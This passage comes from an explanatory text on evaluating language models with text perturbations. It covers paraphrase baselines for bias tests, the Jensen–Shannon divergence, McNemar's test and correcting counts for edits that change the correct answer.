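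4. If no attempt succeeds, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

In one case, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases changed more answers. When the question was whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent.

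Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a 2025 study which had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. Two versions of Llama 3.1 answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. Using five measures of change gave 120 tests. To allow for the number of tests, Yang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Only five tests were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model. None of the effects of gender exceeded those of the paraphrases.

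Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original and edited prompt, and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than chance variation did. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrases on any measure. A test with repeated runs as its only control would therefore probably have reported several effects of style that were no larger than the effect of rewording. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

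The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller Llama's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Yang and colleagues also asked models whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 (the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))). This effect was highly significant, but the gender swap changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

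Flip rates can miss such effects because they ignore changes in confidence. If *P* and *Q* are a model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after an edit, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\frac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The measure of change in the model's probabilities is 0 when they are identical before and after the edit, and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability both times. If confidence in a yes-or-no answer falls from 95 to 85 percent, the measure is about 0.02, but this doesn't count as a flip because the answer stays the same. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that this measure detects effects much more reliably than the flip rate does. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

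DiscrimEval asks models for decisions about people who differ in age, race or gender. On the larger Llama, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 73 percent. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis, none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But this test compares only the size of the changes, not their direction, so it doesn't rule out a consistent bias toward one group. A change of race that raises the log-odds by 1 every time favours one group, while paraphrases that raise them by 1 in half of the cases and lower them by 1 in the other half favour nobody, even though the changes are the same size. Yang and colleagues tested direction for the biographies but not for DiscrimEval.

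They also warn that a paraphrase may change the meaning, which would make the baseline too high, and that 100 patients are too few to rule out small effects. Large edits were hard to match. When the target was to change more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough, and the rest changed too few.

The right baseline for a test with TF-IDF and BERT depends on the claim. If a tester claims that a model changes its answers too easily, changes caused by harmless paraphrases support the claim, so the tester shouldn't subtract them. To show that the model depends on words with high TF-IDF scores in particular, the tester has to show that editing those words changes the model's answers more often than editing the same amount of text elsewhere.

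### Counting changes item by item

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 items before and after editing their text. Fifty answers go from right to wrong and 45 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points, but 9.5 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

McNemar's test checks whether the changes favour one direction. If *b* items went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the statistic is

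$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(50-45)^2}{95}\approx 0.26$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so the fall in accuracy could easily be chance. Items that stayed right or stayed wrong don't enter the formula. The same fall of 0.5 points can therefore be significant if fewer items changed:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | Items changed | McNemar's statistic |
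|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | −0.5 points | 9.5% | 0.26 |
| 58 | 37 | −2.1 points | 9.5% | 4.64 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 points | 0.5% | 5.00 |

With counts as small as those in the last row, the result depends on the version of the test. The exact version gives a *p*-value of 0.063, which is not significant, while the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed count, gives 0.031. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version's false alarm rate averaged about 2 percent, well below the intended limit of 5 percent, so it misses too many real effects. The mid-*p* version never exceeded the limit, and the formula above sometimes did, by at most 0.4 percentage points. They recommend either the mid-*p* version or the formula over the exact version.

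An edit can have an effect even when the result isn't significant, because McNemar's test doesn't measure how many answers changed. To tell whether it did, the tester needs the repeated runs. If 7.5 percent of items changed between right and wrong without any edit, as might happen with the models of Hu and colleagues, 75 of the 95 changes would be expected anyway, and the other 20 could also be chance. If only 1 percent changed in repeated runs, most of the 95 changes would be due to the edit.

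Tran gives an example in which accuracy changed little even though many answers changed. One of perturber's edits, which uses neither TF-IDF nor BERT, swaps commonly confused words such as "of" and "off". On 1,172 science questions, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but each model changed around fifty answers. When one question began "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", a model changed its answer from wind, which is correct, to snow.

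A small net change in accuracy can also be statistically significant. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a significant change of only 1.8 points for one model. A tester should therefore publish both counts, *b* and *c*, along with the change in accuracy.

### Correcting the count

Suppose people check the 50 items that went from right to wrong and find that the edit changed the correct answer in 15 of them. The model may have been right to change its answer there, so 35 errors remain as evidence against it. Hu and colleagues examined 20 such failures by hand and found a smaller share, with three in which the rewording had changed the meaning. An automated judge had approved all 20.

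The tester also has to check the 45 items that seemed to improve. Removing the 15 invalid items from the losses alone leaves 35 losses and 45 gains, which would make the edit look helpful. Some of the gains may also be false, because an answer that matches the old key is wrong if the edit changed the correct answer.

The test can also miss errors among the items that stayed right, because an edit can change the correct answer while the key stays the same. Suppose the model got 800 of the original items right, and 750 of them stayed right by the old key. If the edit changed the correct answer for 4 percent of those 750, the test counted 30 wrong answers as passes.

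Checking all 750 items may be too expensive, in which case testers can check a random sample. Yu and colleagues had two language models screen all 4,200 sets of texts. Three annotators then checked the 26 sets that were flagged or had an invalid assessment, plus a random sample of 210, with ten sets from each combination of dataset and edit. Even if a sample of 210 contains no invalid edits, the true rate could be as high as 1.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 14 items in 1,000. Fourteen is small compared with 95 changes, but it is larger than a net loss of five.

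### What a single result means

For each item, the conclusion depends on whether the output changed and whether the correct answer did:

| Output | Correct answer | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | If the first output was right, the model made an error on the edited text. If it was wrong, the model may have corrected itself or made a different error. Either way, the answer was unstable, and repeated runs are needed to tell whether the edit was the cause. |
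| Changed | Changed | The model responded to the new text, which is not a weakness in itself. The new output is an error only if it doesn't match the new correct answer. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model passed the invariance test on this item. If the output was wrong before, it is still wrong. |
| Unchanged | Changed | If the first output was right, the model missed the change and is now wrong. A sensitivity test counts this as a failure, but an invariance test with the old answer key counts it as a pass. |

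The table doesn't cover texts that no longer have a correct answer once their keywords are deleted. For these texts, an unchanged, confident answer is a warning sign, as it was in the input reduction experiments. If people can still work out the answer from the remaining words, the item belongs in the third row, and an unchanged answer is a pass.
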